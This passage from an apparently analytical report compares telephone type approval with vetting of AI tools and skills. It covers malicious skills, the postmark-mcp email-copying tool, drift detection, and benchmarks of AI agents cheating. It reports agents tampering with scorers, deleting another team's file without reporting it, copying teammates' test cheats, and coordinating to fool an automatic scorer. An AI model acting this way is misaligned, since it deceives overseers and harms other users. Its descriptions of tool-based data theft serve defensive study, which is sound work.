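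Part of the difference may come from the standard of proof. Liu and colleagues first used software to search for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords, and a language model to look for manipulative instructions. They then ran each of the 4,287 skills this flagged in an isolated environment containing fake credentials. Two researchers examined by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously, and counted a skill as malicious only if the abuse looked intentional. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so the test could have missed a skill that waited longer before acting.

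A strict standard of proof can't explain the whole gap, though. Even if all 4,287 candidates had been malicious, the rate would have been 4.4 per cent, still well below ClawHub's. Either the first search missed many malicious skills or ClawHub really did have a higher share of them.

Differences between the directories probably explain the different rates of malicious skills. The two community directories mainly indexed public GitHub repositories, so they included many ordinary developers' files. ClawHub was smaller and accepted uploads directly, so one attacker could change its rate a lot. In the larger study, a single attacker who used templates to imitate well-known brands produced 54 per cent of the malicious skills, or about 85. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the 98,380 skills studied, but would have been 3 per cent of those in the ClawHub audit.

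In a later study, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned about 134,000 skills on ClawHub and two other marketplaces and confirmed 131 as malicious, roughly 0.1 per cent. The true number is likely to be higher, because they looked mainly for malicious instructions rather than malicious code and set their detector to raise few false alarms. Their total combines all three marketplaces, so it cannot show whether ClawHub had improved.

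All these rates are percentages of listings, so a rate of 0.16 per cent does not mean that a user faces a 0.16 per cent risk. A malicious skill does no harm if nobody installs it, but a popular one could affect thousands of people.

After the February audit, ClawHub began scanning skills automatically. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, later reported five malicious skills that the scanning had not blocked. Calculating the scanner's miss rate would also require knowing how many malicious skills it stopped.

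Scanning is hard because legitimate skills also read passwords and contact outside servers. One earlier study flagged 26.1 per cent of skills as potentially risky, and a scanner from the technology company Cisco put 10.7 per cent in its most serious category. When Liu and colleagues tested scanners that only read the files, at most 1.1 per cent of the skills flagged by the best one were malicious. A directory that blocked everything such a scanner flagged would turn away about 90 honest suppliers for each attacker. Scanners also miss malicious skills that are disguised. Of the 131 skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 82 were disguised as something harmless, and most of those got past the existing scanners that the team tried.

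Running a skill and watching what it does gives much better evidence, as a laboratory test did for a telephone, but takes more work. One research team did this for more than 4,000 skills, which suggests that a large platform could do it for every new skill in its directory. The two community directories also acted when given evidence, removing all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. However, removing a listing does not delete the copies that people have already installed.

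### Platforms that judge their competitors

AI platforms have much the same conflict of interest as BT had when it tested and approved its competitors' telephones. Microsoft's catalogue of tools for building AI assistants includes Microsoft's own Outlook mail and calendar tools as well as other companies' products, such as Box (Microsoft). OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding features that outside suppliers also sell.

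Under OpenAI's rules, plugins should do things that are "not natively supported by the products' built-in capabilities" (OpenAI). Read strictly, this gives OpenAI a reason to refuse a plugin that summarises documents better than ChatGPT does, because it competes with a built-in feature. A plugin already in the directory could also be at risk if OpenAI later builds the same feature. A telephone company with such a rule could have refused every rival telephone, since it already supplied telephones.

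OpenAI could defend the rule as a quality measure. A model with two tools for the same job may pick the worse one, and users gain little from plugins that imitate what ChatGPT already does. But the rule is hard to justify as a security measure, because duplicating a built-in feature doesn't make a tool more dangerous. The rule is worded as "should", so OpenAI may apply it loosely.

Other rules serve both security and the platform's commercial interests. OpenAI forbids suppliers from writing descriptions that tell the model to prefer their plugin over others. Without that rule, every supplier would have a reason to manipulate the model, and attackers could go unnoticed among them. But the guidelines apply to outside plugins and do not prevent OpenAI from steering the model towards its own features. OpenAI also refuses unofficial plugins that mainly connect to somebody else's service. This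 keeps strangers from handling users' accounts, but it also excludes the kind of independent supplier that opened up the telephone market.

A platform can favour its own products without refusing anyone. OpenAI may suggest plugins that users like during a conversation or place them higher in the directory. Claude's directory ranks connectors by use, which leaves less room for favouritism but helps already popular ones (Anthropic). Anthropic also measures how often Claude's users call each connector's tools and how often the calls fail. A supplier sees these figures only for its own connectors (Anthropic), while Anthropic can see which outside products are succeeding and might be worth copying. There is no evidence here that it has used the figures to choose products to copy.

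On an older page, Anthropic called the directory "a level playing field", with no fee and one review process for everyone, but it also mentioned rare exceptions to the standard terms for strategic partners. Outsiders can do little to check a promise of equal treatment. OpenAI, for example, emails the supplier its reasons for a rejection, so nobody else can compare how it treats rivals and other suppliers.

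The platforms' best argument for keeping control is security. A malicious tool description works by influencing a particular model, and the company that trained the model knows most about what influences it. That company can also block a tool within minutes of learning about an attack, and its users will blame it if it doesn't. ClawHub is an example of the danger of admitting almost everyone to a directory. These are good reasons for a platform to test tools and be able to block them in an emergency, but weaker reasons to let it decide alone whether to list a competitor's harmless product, because that decision needs no special knowledge of the model.

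For now, being refused a directory listing is less serious than being refused approval was for a telephone supplier. A British customer who connected an unapproved telephone committed an offence, whereas a Claude user can add a server that Anthropic has not reviewed as a custom connector by entering its address. OpenAI also allows private connections to unlisted servers. A refused supplier can still reach customers who already know about it, but new customers won't find it through the directory's searches and recommendations. An attacker can use the same route by persuading somebody to paste in an address, so even a strict directory protects only people who use just the tools listed in it.

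## Tools that change after approval: the postmark-mcp case and proposed remedies

On 15 September 2025 somebody using the name phanpak published an email tool, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The tool let an AI assistant send messages through Postmark, a company that delivers password resets, receipts and other email for businesses. The first 15 versions did only that, but version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, also sent copies of users' messages to an address that phanpak apparently controlled.

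An examiner who tested postmark-mcp on its first day would have found nothing wrong, because the problem appeared only later. BABT guarded against later changes to telephones by monitoring factories. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to guard against changes in AI tools, and postmark-mcp is a good test case for them because its code is public.

### One added line

Postmark had written a server called postmark-mcp and put the code on GitHub, but not on npm. phanpak copied the code and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark later said it had nothing to do with the package and called it an impersonation.

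Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) prints the code of the last version, 1.0.18. A model calls the tool "sendEmail" with a recipient, a subject and the text. The program builds a message from these, passes it to Postmark and returns a reply that begins "Email sent successfully!" and repeats the recipient and subject. The added line put another address in the message's BCC field, where the other recipients cannot see it, and the reply doesn't mention it. Snyk found no other notable change since version 1.0.15, so the tool's name, inputs and replies stayed the same.

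The copies went through Postmark from the user's own account, so a firewall that let the tool contact only Postmark would not have blocked them. They did appear in the account's email log, where Snyk told users to look. A second tool in the package, for sending messages from templates, lacked the extra line, so the common claim that the package copied every email is slightly exaggerated.

The tool's version number was also unreliable. Version 1.0.18 reported its version to AI applications as 1.0.0, and an information file in the package listed it as 1.0.14. This looks more like carelessness than deceit, but a platform that relied on the version the tool reported would have missed the update.

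### What the download figures show

Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, reported about 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) reported a total of 1,643. Both figures can be right because the package was available for only about ten days.

Koi called its estimate of the number of victims a "guestimate". It assumed that 20 per cent of the 1,500 downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That makes 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But one organisation can download a package many times, some of the downloads were of the clean versions, and Koi gave no evidence for the 20 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeated the figure of 300 organisations but put the number of users at 15,000, ten times too many. None of these reports names a confirmed victim.

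Koi also warned that a tool can work safely for months before it becomes malicious. That may be true of other tools, but Snyk's dates leave only about two days for all 15 clean versions of this one. Users had other reasons to trust it. The package carried the name of a known company, and phanpak had published 31 other packages and seemed to be a genuine developer in Paris. For anyone designing an approval scheme, two days is more worrying than several months. BABT typically took eight to 12 weeks to approve a telephone, and this tool went from clean to malicious and then disappeared in less time than that.

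Koi says its software flagged version 1.0.16 as soon as the tool's behaviour changed. Koi published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the release. phanpak gave no explanation and deleted the package from npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed it as malicious the next day. Even after the deletion, existing installations went on copying email until their owners removed them.

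### Changes that nobody intended as harm

Tools also drift for ordinary reasons. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 59 tools on 16 MCP servers answered a fixed set of requests. They repeated these requests eleven times over 77 days, keeping every server at its original version. Answers from seven tools changed by more than their usual variation.

| Tools | What changed | Cause |
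|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecasts and air quality | New weather data |
| One tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation | Its recommendations | Probably the online service that the tool queries |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The form of their error messages | A reinstallation, which probably brought in a different version of a shared software library |

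Seven out of 59 is about 12 per cent, but this is not a rate of dangerous changes. A weather tool's answers should change over eleven weeks, and new error messages rarely harm anyone. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven. They also chose well-regarded servers whose tools only read data and needed no password, so their census provides little evidence about tools that send or delete things.

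The documentation tool is the most instructive of the seven. Its answers had changed by 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days, on a scale from 0 (the same answers) to 1 (completely different). Two other tools on the same server did not change. The researchers had the same version of the server installed throughout, so they could not have detected the change from the version number.

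Rules that rely on suppliers to report changes have a problem when the change happens in somebody else's library or online service. By 1994 BABT let telephone manufacturers certify most of their own changes, and a manufacturer at least knew when it had switched to a new capacitor. A tool's supplier may not know that a library or service it depends on has changed, and it can't certify a change it doesn't know about.

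Such changes could affect many AI skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. Of the 2,871 that relied on other people's software, 2,830 did not specify an exact version for at least one item of that software. A user who installs a skill in March and again in June may therefore get different software, even if the skill's author has changed nothing.

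### Signatures and fixed versions

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, so signatures prove where software came from.

An origin check could have stopped postmark-mcp, because the package did not come from Postmark. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that the genuine server from GitHub would have kept users safe. But the check works only if the user knows whose signature to expect. phanpak could have signed every version, including 1.0.16, with a valid key. And if a dishonest employee at Postmark had added the same line to the genuine server, the company's signature would also have been valid. Semgrep has a similar objection to the stricter publishing rules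 GitHub announced for npm after other attacks that September. The rules make developers' accounts harder to hijack, but they do not stop people from trusting the wrong developer.

Users can also pin a tool, which means setting their computers to keep using one release. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have been safe, but anyone who first installed it after 17 September could have pinned a version that stole email. Users also need updates to repair faults, so they must eventually decide whether to trust a new release. When a tool runs on its supplier's computers, users have no copy to pin.

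Some software instead stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and raises an alarm if the description changes. Chen and colleagues note that this cannot detect when a tool's behaviour changes but its description stays the same, as happened with postmark-mcp.

### Comparing a tool with its earlier answers

ProbeID, Chen and colleagues' system, checks whether a tool's behaviour has changed. When a platform admits a tool, ProbeID sends it a large set of valid requests, called probes, and stores the answers. It strips out details that change on every call, such as timestamps. Before an AI agent uses the tool, ProbeID resends a random selection of the probes. It scores each new answer against the stored one, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a complete difference, and the average score is the tool's distance from the original.

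Suppose a platform has admitted a tool that converts units, and an impostor then appears with the same name and description. The impostor converts most units correctly but gets kilograms wrong. ProbeID sends both tools the same probes and picks the one with the smaller distance from the original. If neither is close to the original, or the two distances are nearly equal, it picks neither.

More probes make a mistake less likely. According to Chen and colleagues, the probability of choosing a wrong tool is no more than δ if

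m > (2/γ²) × ln(2(n + k)/δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of probes that ProbeID sends to each candidate.
- n is the number of tools in the registry to begin with, and k is the number of impostors that people have added, so ProbeID never has more than n + k candidates to compare.
- γ (gamma) is the margin. Every wrong tool's expected distance from the original must exceed the right tool's by at least this much.
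- δ (delta) is the probability of error that the platform is willing to accept.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

This example uses ten candidates, a margin of 0.2 and an acceptable error of 5 per cent (0.05). If the right tool always repeats its stored answers, a margin of 0.2 could mean that each wrong tool gives a completely different answer to one probe in five. The first part of the formula is 2/0.04, which is 50. The second is the natural logarithm of 20/0.05, which is about 5.99. Their product is 299.6, so 300 probes are enough. Each of the ten candidates must answer all 300, which makes 3,000 calls.

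The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of sample averages. If m independent scores all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With n + k candidates, the probability that at least one average is off by that much is at most n + k times this bound. ProbeID chooses correctly if every average is off by less than half the margin, because a wrong tool then cannot appear closer to the original than the right one. Setting ε to γ/2 and requiring the combined bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

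Adding impostors increases the number of probes only slightly, from 300 with ten candidates to 335 with 20. Subtle changes take many more probes to detect, and halving the margin to 0.1 raises the number to about 1,200.

After an ordinary update, there is usually only one candidate, the tool the agent already uses. ProbeID then compares that tool's distance from the original with a threshold based on how much the original's answers normally vary. This takes about 185 probes for the same margin and error.

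### When the guarantee holds

These calculations assume that the tool was working correctly at admission, when its answers were stored. If it was already misbehaving, ProbeID will treat the misbehaviour as correct. They also assume that ProbeID chooses its probes at random and that the answer to one does not depend on the others, which rules out many tools that remember earlier requests. The formula for several candidates also assumes that the genuine tool is among them. The most important assumption is that the probes reach the inputs on which the tool has changed.

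Chen and colleagues tested that last condition by giving an AI agent 16 tasks that used calculators and unit converters, after secretly replacing the servers with versions that gave some wrong answers. Without ProbeID, the agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the 16 tasks. With ProbeID, which used up to 512 probes for each tool, it still received wrong values in nine.

All the remaining errors came from two tools. One calculated a property of a stored matrix, but the probes referred to matrices that had not been stored, so the genuine and altered versions both returned a message that the matrix did not exist. The other converted several quantities at once, and ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, none of which reached the altered part. More probes of the same kind would not have helped with either tool.

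In the same experiment, ProbeID never refused an unaltered tool. Every task passed the test that Chen and colleagues used to grade the agent, even when the agent had received wrong values. A platform that checked only whether its agents finished their tasks would not have detected these errors.

The checks required 126,428 probe calls for 16 tasks. A simpler comparison, which recorded only whether each answer was the same or different, protected about as many tasks with 8,412 calls. When Chen and colleagues applied the simpler comparison to the final round of their eleven-week census, it rejected only three of the seven tools that had changed. Three of the four it missed had only one stored probe each.

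ProbeID's full check can also block legitimate improvements. In another experiment, the researchers reworded tools' error messages, and the check refused all 16 tools whose answers changed as a result. The platform would then have to record a new set of answers for each tool, which amounts to approving it again. Reapproval may be justified when a tool changes how it calculates a drug dose, but it is a lot of work for a clearer error message.

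A dishonest supplier may also try to recognise the test. Suppose an impostor tool answers 90 per cent of requests correctly. The chance that it fails at least one of 32 random probes is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97 per cent. But if the supplier knows which probes to expect, it can make the tool answer those correctly and cheat on everything else. Each check reveals some of the stored probes to the tool, so a platform that keeps using the same set gradually reveals all of it.

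ProbeID could not have caught postmark-mcp, because versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 gave the same kind of reply to the same request. The margin was therefore zero, and no number of probes would have been enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect theft that leaves a tool's answers unchanged.

An examiner could easily have found the extra recipient by sending an email through a test account at Postmark and then reading the account's log. This test works because the examiner looks at what the tool did as well as what it replied. It would have failed if postmark-mcp had run on phanpak's own computers, because phanpak could have kept a copy of each message before passing it to Postmark.

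### Limiting what a tool can reach

A platform can also limit the damage a tool can do, whether or not the tool has changed. Metere proposes two limits: a signed document that admits a server, and a list of the tools the host may call on it.

The server publishes the document at a fixed web address. The document gives the server's identity, publisher and version, and the most sensitive class of data that the server may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted". Before the first call, the host checks that it trusts the key that signed the document, that the key has not expired, and that the key's holder has authority to vouch for that class of data. It then verifies the signature and checks that the class is high enough for the data it wants to send. If the document names web addresses, the server must be at one of them. In strict mode, the host refuses the connection if any check fails,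 while in a more permissive mode it only warns. A hospital could use this to keep patient records away from a server cleared only for internal memos.

The list of permitted tools still applies after the host has admitted the server. If a malicious email causes the model to call a tool named "delete_everything" on Google's Gmail server, Enclawed's software blocks the call. Google does not publish Metere's signed document, so Enclawed relies on its own signed file describing the connection. The Gmail example therefore demonstrates the tool list but not the server's document.

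The list works well against one kind of drift, the addition of new tools. Postmark reports that its genuine server grew from four tools to 24 in about a year. A host with a list would have kept to the original four until somebody added more, while a host that trusted the server would have gained 20 tools without anyone deciding to allow them.

Metere tested the list by having a language model invent 27,025 different tool names that might get past it, and the software rejected them all. The result is reassuring but unsurprising, because the software accepts only exact matches. The test does not cover permitted tools that misbehave.

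Metere acknowledges other gaps. A server has one clearance for all its tools, so a harmless search tool has the same clearance as one that sends confidential files. There is no way yet to revoke a compromised key online, and the signed documents have no expiry date. Metere leaves changes after admission to a separate monitoring system.

Neither limit would have stopped postmark-mcp, because "sendEmail" belongs on any sensible list for an email tool. The host could check the recipient the model chose, but not the one the tool added afterwards. Postmark's service was better placed to block the copies. If it let customers restrict who could receive their email, a company that wrote only to its own staff could have blocked the extra address, but a shop that sends receipts to the public could not. Postmark has since introduced a limit on which computers may send email through an account, but this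 would not have helped, because the malicious tool ran on its users' own computers.

### Permissions that nobody checks

Setting a limit on a component requires knowing what it needs to do. A skill's author can list tools in its header, and the list looks like a set of permissions. Pandey and colleagues' software could read the headers of 6,061 skills, and only 770 of those skills listed any tools. Nothing checked the lists against what the skills contained.

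The list tells the agent which tools the skill may use without asking the user first. It doesn't restrict the skill, either. In at least one major agent, the skill can still call every other tool, although the user may have to confirm. Listing a tool therefore makes the skill more powerful, and the author loses only a little convenience by leaving it out.

The researchers estimated that 457 of the 770 lists left out something the skill could do, most often running commands on the user's computer or sending data over the internet. Listing tools the skill did not need was also common, and some lists had both errors. Only 166 lists matched the skill. The format has no category for reading passwords, so authors could not declare it.

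Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions found the opposite problem, that developers asked for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone blocks an app from using anything it has not requested, so developers request extra permissions. A skill can use things it has not listed, so its author has little reason to make the list complete.

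Their figures are less certain than they look, because an AI model judged what each skill could do, and Metano Labs, where several of the authors work, built the scanner and has an interest in its results. A skill that can do more than it declares isn't necessarily malicious, and the scanner classed only 338 of the 6,309 skills as malicious or suspicious. But the main finding doesn't depend on a model's judgement, because anyone can count how many headers list tools. Seven out of eight skills list none, so a platform that wanted to enforce declared permissions today would have nothing to enforce for those skills.

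### Which remedy does the work of a factory check?

BABT's factory checks compared production telephones with the tested sample. A signature can't do this, because it shows who made a product, not whether the maker has changed it for the worse. A list of permitted tools serves a purpose closer to that of AT&T's protective devices.

ProbeID comes closest of the three. It is much like taking a telephone from the production line and measuring it again. But a meter could detect most of the harms that telephone rules covered, while a tool's answers reveal much less about the harm it does. Repeated testing can therefore replace a factory check for a unit converter, where only the answers matter, but not for an email tool.

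For tools and skills that users install as files, a platform can examine each new release before anyone receives it, which is closer to what BABT did. Comparing version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp with the previous version would have shown a new line containing a stranger's email address. Koi's discovery suggests that software can spot such a change, although Koi sells the software and this was an easy case. An attacker could have hidden the same instruction in a library the tool relied on, so the comparison would have to include those libraries.

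Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor could examine a skill's files to determine what it can do, and attach the result to that exact version. Any later version would need a new assessment. The system, which they have not built, would resemble a type approval that lapses whenever the product changes.

None of this is possible when the tool runs on its supplier's computers and the platform cannot see the code. BABT could insist on monitoring a factory because a manufacturer that refused would not get approval. An AI platform could similarly require suppliers to submit every release or let the platform run the tool itself. A small supplier might agree in order to reach the platform's users. Google is unlikely to agree to this for Gmail, so a platform that connects to it has to rely on a short list of permitted tools and on Google's reputation. A supplier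 like phanpak has no such reputation, so the platform could rely only on the list.

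## AI models as components: same interface, different behaviour

Reading a supplier's code helps much less when the component is itself an AI model. Anyone who opened the postmark-mcp package could have found the line that stole email. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and no examiner can read those numbers and predict how the model will handle a particular request. The examiner has to run the model many times and count how often each result occurs.

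Suppose the supplier of "review_contract", the tool that returns a model's opinion of a contract, replaces the model with a cheaper one. The MCP messages would look the same. How much could the tool's behaviour change?

### From 0.8 to 62.8 per cent on the same tasks

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its benchmarks compares how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table gives scores for eight of the 20 models.

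| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. Approval of one version is also weak evidence about the next. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

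Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free space in a cache shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report (Faisal's example). If that agent were a tool behind MCP, the platform would send a request to free some space and receive a reply that 9,100 MB was free. An agent that had deleted 9,100 MB of abandoned files could send the same reply. A stricter message format would not help, because a cheat passes the check without doing the job.

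The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's score runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences between models may be due to chance, though the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 clearly isn't. The ranking depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, according to Faisal. A buyer who wanted a single safety score would have to decide which hazard mattered most. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

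Other benchmarks give different cheating rates, so a rate depends on the tasks as well as the model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, caught all five models it examined cheating in cybersecurity tests, with GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent. Thaman's (2026) *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models chances to skip verification steps or tamper with the functions that graded them, and the lowest rate was zero.

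### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Other agents' work can change the rate too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code that recognised a test's inputs. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer the test required.

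Of the agents that worked alone, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four and 16. The teams worked in rounds, and each team shared a file of the code that its members had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

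The rise from 7 to 94 per cent has more than one cause. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33 per cent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Given the same sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. A problem that tempts one agent may also tempt its teammates, which would raise the 94 per cent figure without any copying. A later experiment better isolates the effect of the accepted cheats, because Vaid wrote the shared file in advance and varied only the number of them in it.

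| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A laboratory that tested GPT-4.1 without showing it a teammate's cheat would have measured a cheating rate of 9 per cent. A customer who put the same model, with the same instructions, into a team where one cheat had got through could expect a rate closer to 86 per cent. The component had not changed, so the customer could not have learned of the difference by checking its signature or fixing its version.

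In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated anyway. Honest teammates could also raise the rate of cheating. Of the agents that saw correct code from six teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those given an empty file (Vaid). A platform could therefore have this problem even if it admitted no bad components.

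The effect also spread through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12 per cent. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, where agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap nearly disappeared. The influence seems to spread mostly through the text that agents share, so clearing that text between jobs may be an easy precaution.

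The tasks were all programming problems that no agent could complete honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates probably overstate what happens in ordinary work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although it cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. Vaid doesn't treat the ranking as settled and cites another study, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

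### Pairs, triples and chains of skills

A customer could add up the loads of the telephones sharing a line's ringing current, but the effects of AI components don't add up in the same way. The model chooses each step using every tool's description and every earlier result, so one component can change how the model uses another. A laboratory could therefore correctly approve an email search tool and a tool that sends messages, yet miss the danger of having the two together.

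Tools can be tested together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A set of n components contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Fifty components make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and adding one more creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new triples. The 369 connectors in Claude's directory in June 2026 make 67,896 pairs and about 8.3 million triples. Each supplier can change its component at any time, and the order in which the model calls the tools can also matter.

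Most combinations are harmless, so an examiner could skip them given a reliable way to identify the dangerous ones. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attempts this by examining each skill separately and giving it two kinds of label. The first covers what the skill's output might contain, such as passwords or unchecked text from strangers. The second covers what could go wrong with its input, for example because the skill runs commands or sends data over the internet. Nine rules then list the dangerous pairings. If one skill outputs passwords and another sends data out, the rules flag a possible leak. The work grows with the number of skills rather than the number of combinations. These labels are similar to one stating which parts of the "lethal trifecta" a tool supplies, but with finer categories.

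Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. It found at least one risky link for 499 of them and mapped a network of 75,373 connections, in which every high-risk skill connects to the rest. The researchers conclude that any two of these skills could easily set off an attack when combined.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the network joins two skills whenever they share a type of risk, even if neither could feed the other. Two skills that could both leak a password, for example, don't necessarily form a chain. Of the connections, 28,441 concern "fact poisoning", in which manipulative text ends up in an agent's stored settings. That is exactly the number of pairs 239 skills can form, which suggests that SkillProbe joined every skill of that type to every other. Guo and colleagues also did not carry out the 75,373 attacks.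 They cite an earlier study in which attackers chained individually harmless tools, with success rates above 90 per cent. That study is better evidence that chains are dangerous, but it doesn't show how common dangerous pairs are in a directory.

The labels also depend on which model assigns them. SkillProbe uses an AI model to judge each skill, and Guo and colleagues compared eight models on ClawHub's 20 most popular skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 55 per cent outright, while GPT-5.2-Codex and one other model approved 95 per cent. Two laboratories measuring a telephone's voltage should not disagree that much. All eight models flagged the same skill, so they could agree on a clear case, but a supplier whose skill one model held back could probably have got it through with another.

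### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose a laboratory tests "review_contract" on 3,000 contracts, chosen at random from the kind customers will send, and finds no serious failure. If the tool failed on one contract in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. The laboratory can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

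By the same rule, the 84 clean cases for Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiment support only an upper limit of about 3.5 per cent on the rate. This is consistent with Gray Swan's interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, even before allowing for the different tasks.

Whether 0.1 per cent is good enough depends on how the component is used. If customers submit a million contracts a year, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 1,000 serious failures a year. Supporting a limit of 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the original 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent. Running 3,000 trials on each pair in a set of 50 components would take about 3.7 million trials, and doing the same for each triple would take another 58.8 million. Computers can run many trials at once, but somebody has to pay for them and check the results.

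The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on all four tries, 16 correct answers in all, the average fell to 85.8 per cent.

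If errors fell at random, the drop would have been much larger. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster, with a model failing repeatedly on some questions and hardly ever on others. A laboratory that ran 30 contracts 100 times each would have 3,000 results, but evidence about only 30 contracts. Likewise, most of Vaid's experiments used 84 agents to make six attempts at each of 14 problems.

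Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so their figures understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions. They also tested single answers without tools. An agent that takes 20 steps has more chances to go wrong, although it may also detect and correct a mistake.

Trials can also lose their independence if the agents communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer (Faisal). In an AISI test that month, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 publicly posted its account password so that other agents on the same test could use it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Counting each of those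 agents as a separate trial would exaggerate the evidence.

The examiner must also recognise a failure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) points out that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. It builds loopholes into the tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find unplanned ones.

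Finally, the result covers only the conditions that the laboratory sampled. If all 3,000 contracts were English leases, it does not show how the tool handles French employment contracts, or contracts from somebody who is trying to make it fail. An attacker can search for the one wording in a million that works and then use it every time, so a low failure rate on random inputs is no protection. The result also depends on how much computing power the test allows. AISI found that raising this limit changed which tasks agents could complete, and an agent that can do more may also find more ways to cheat.

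### Models that recognise a test

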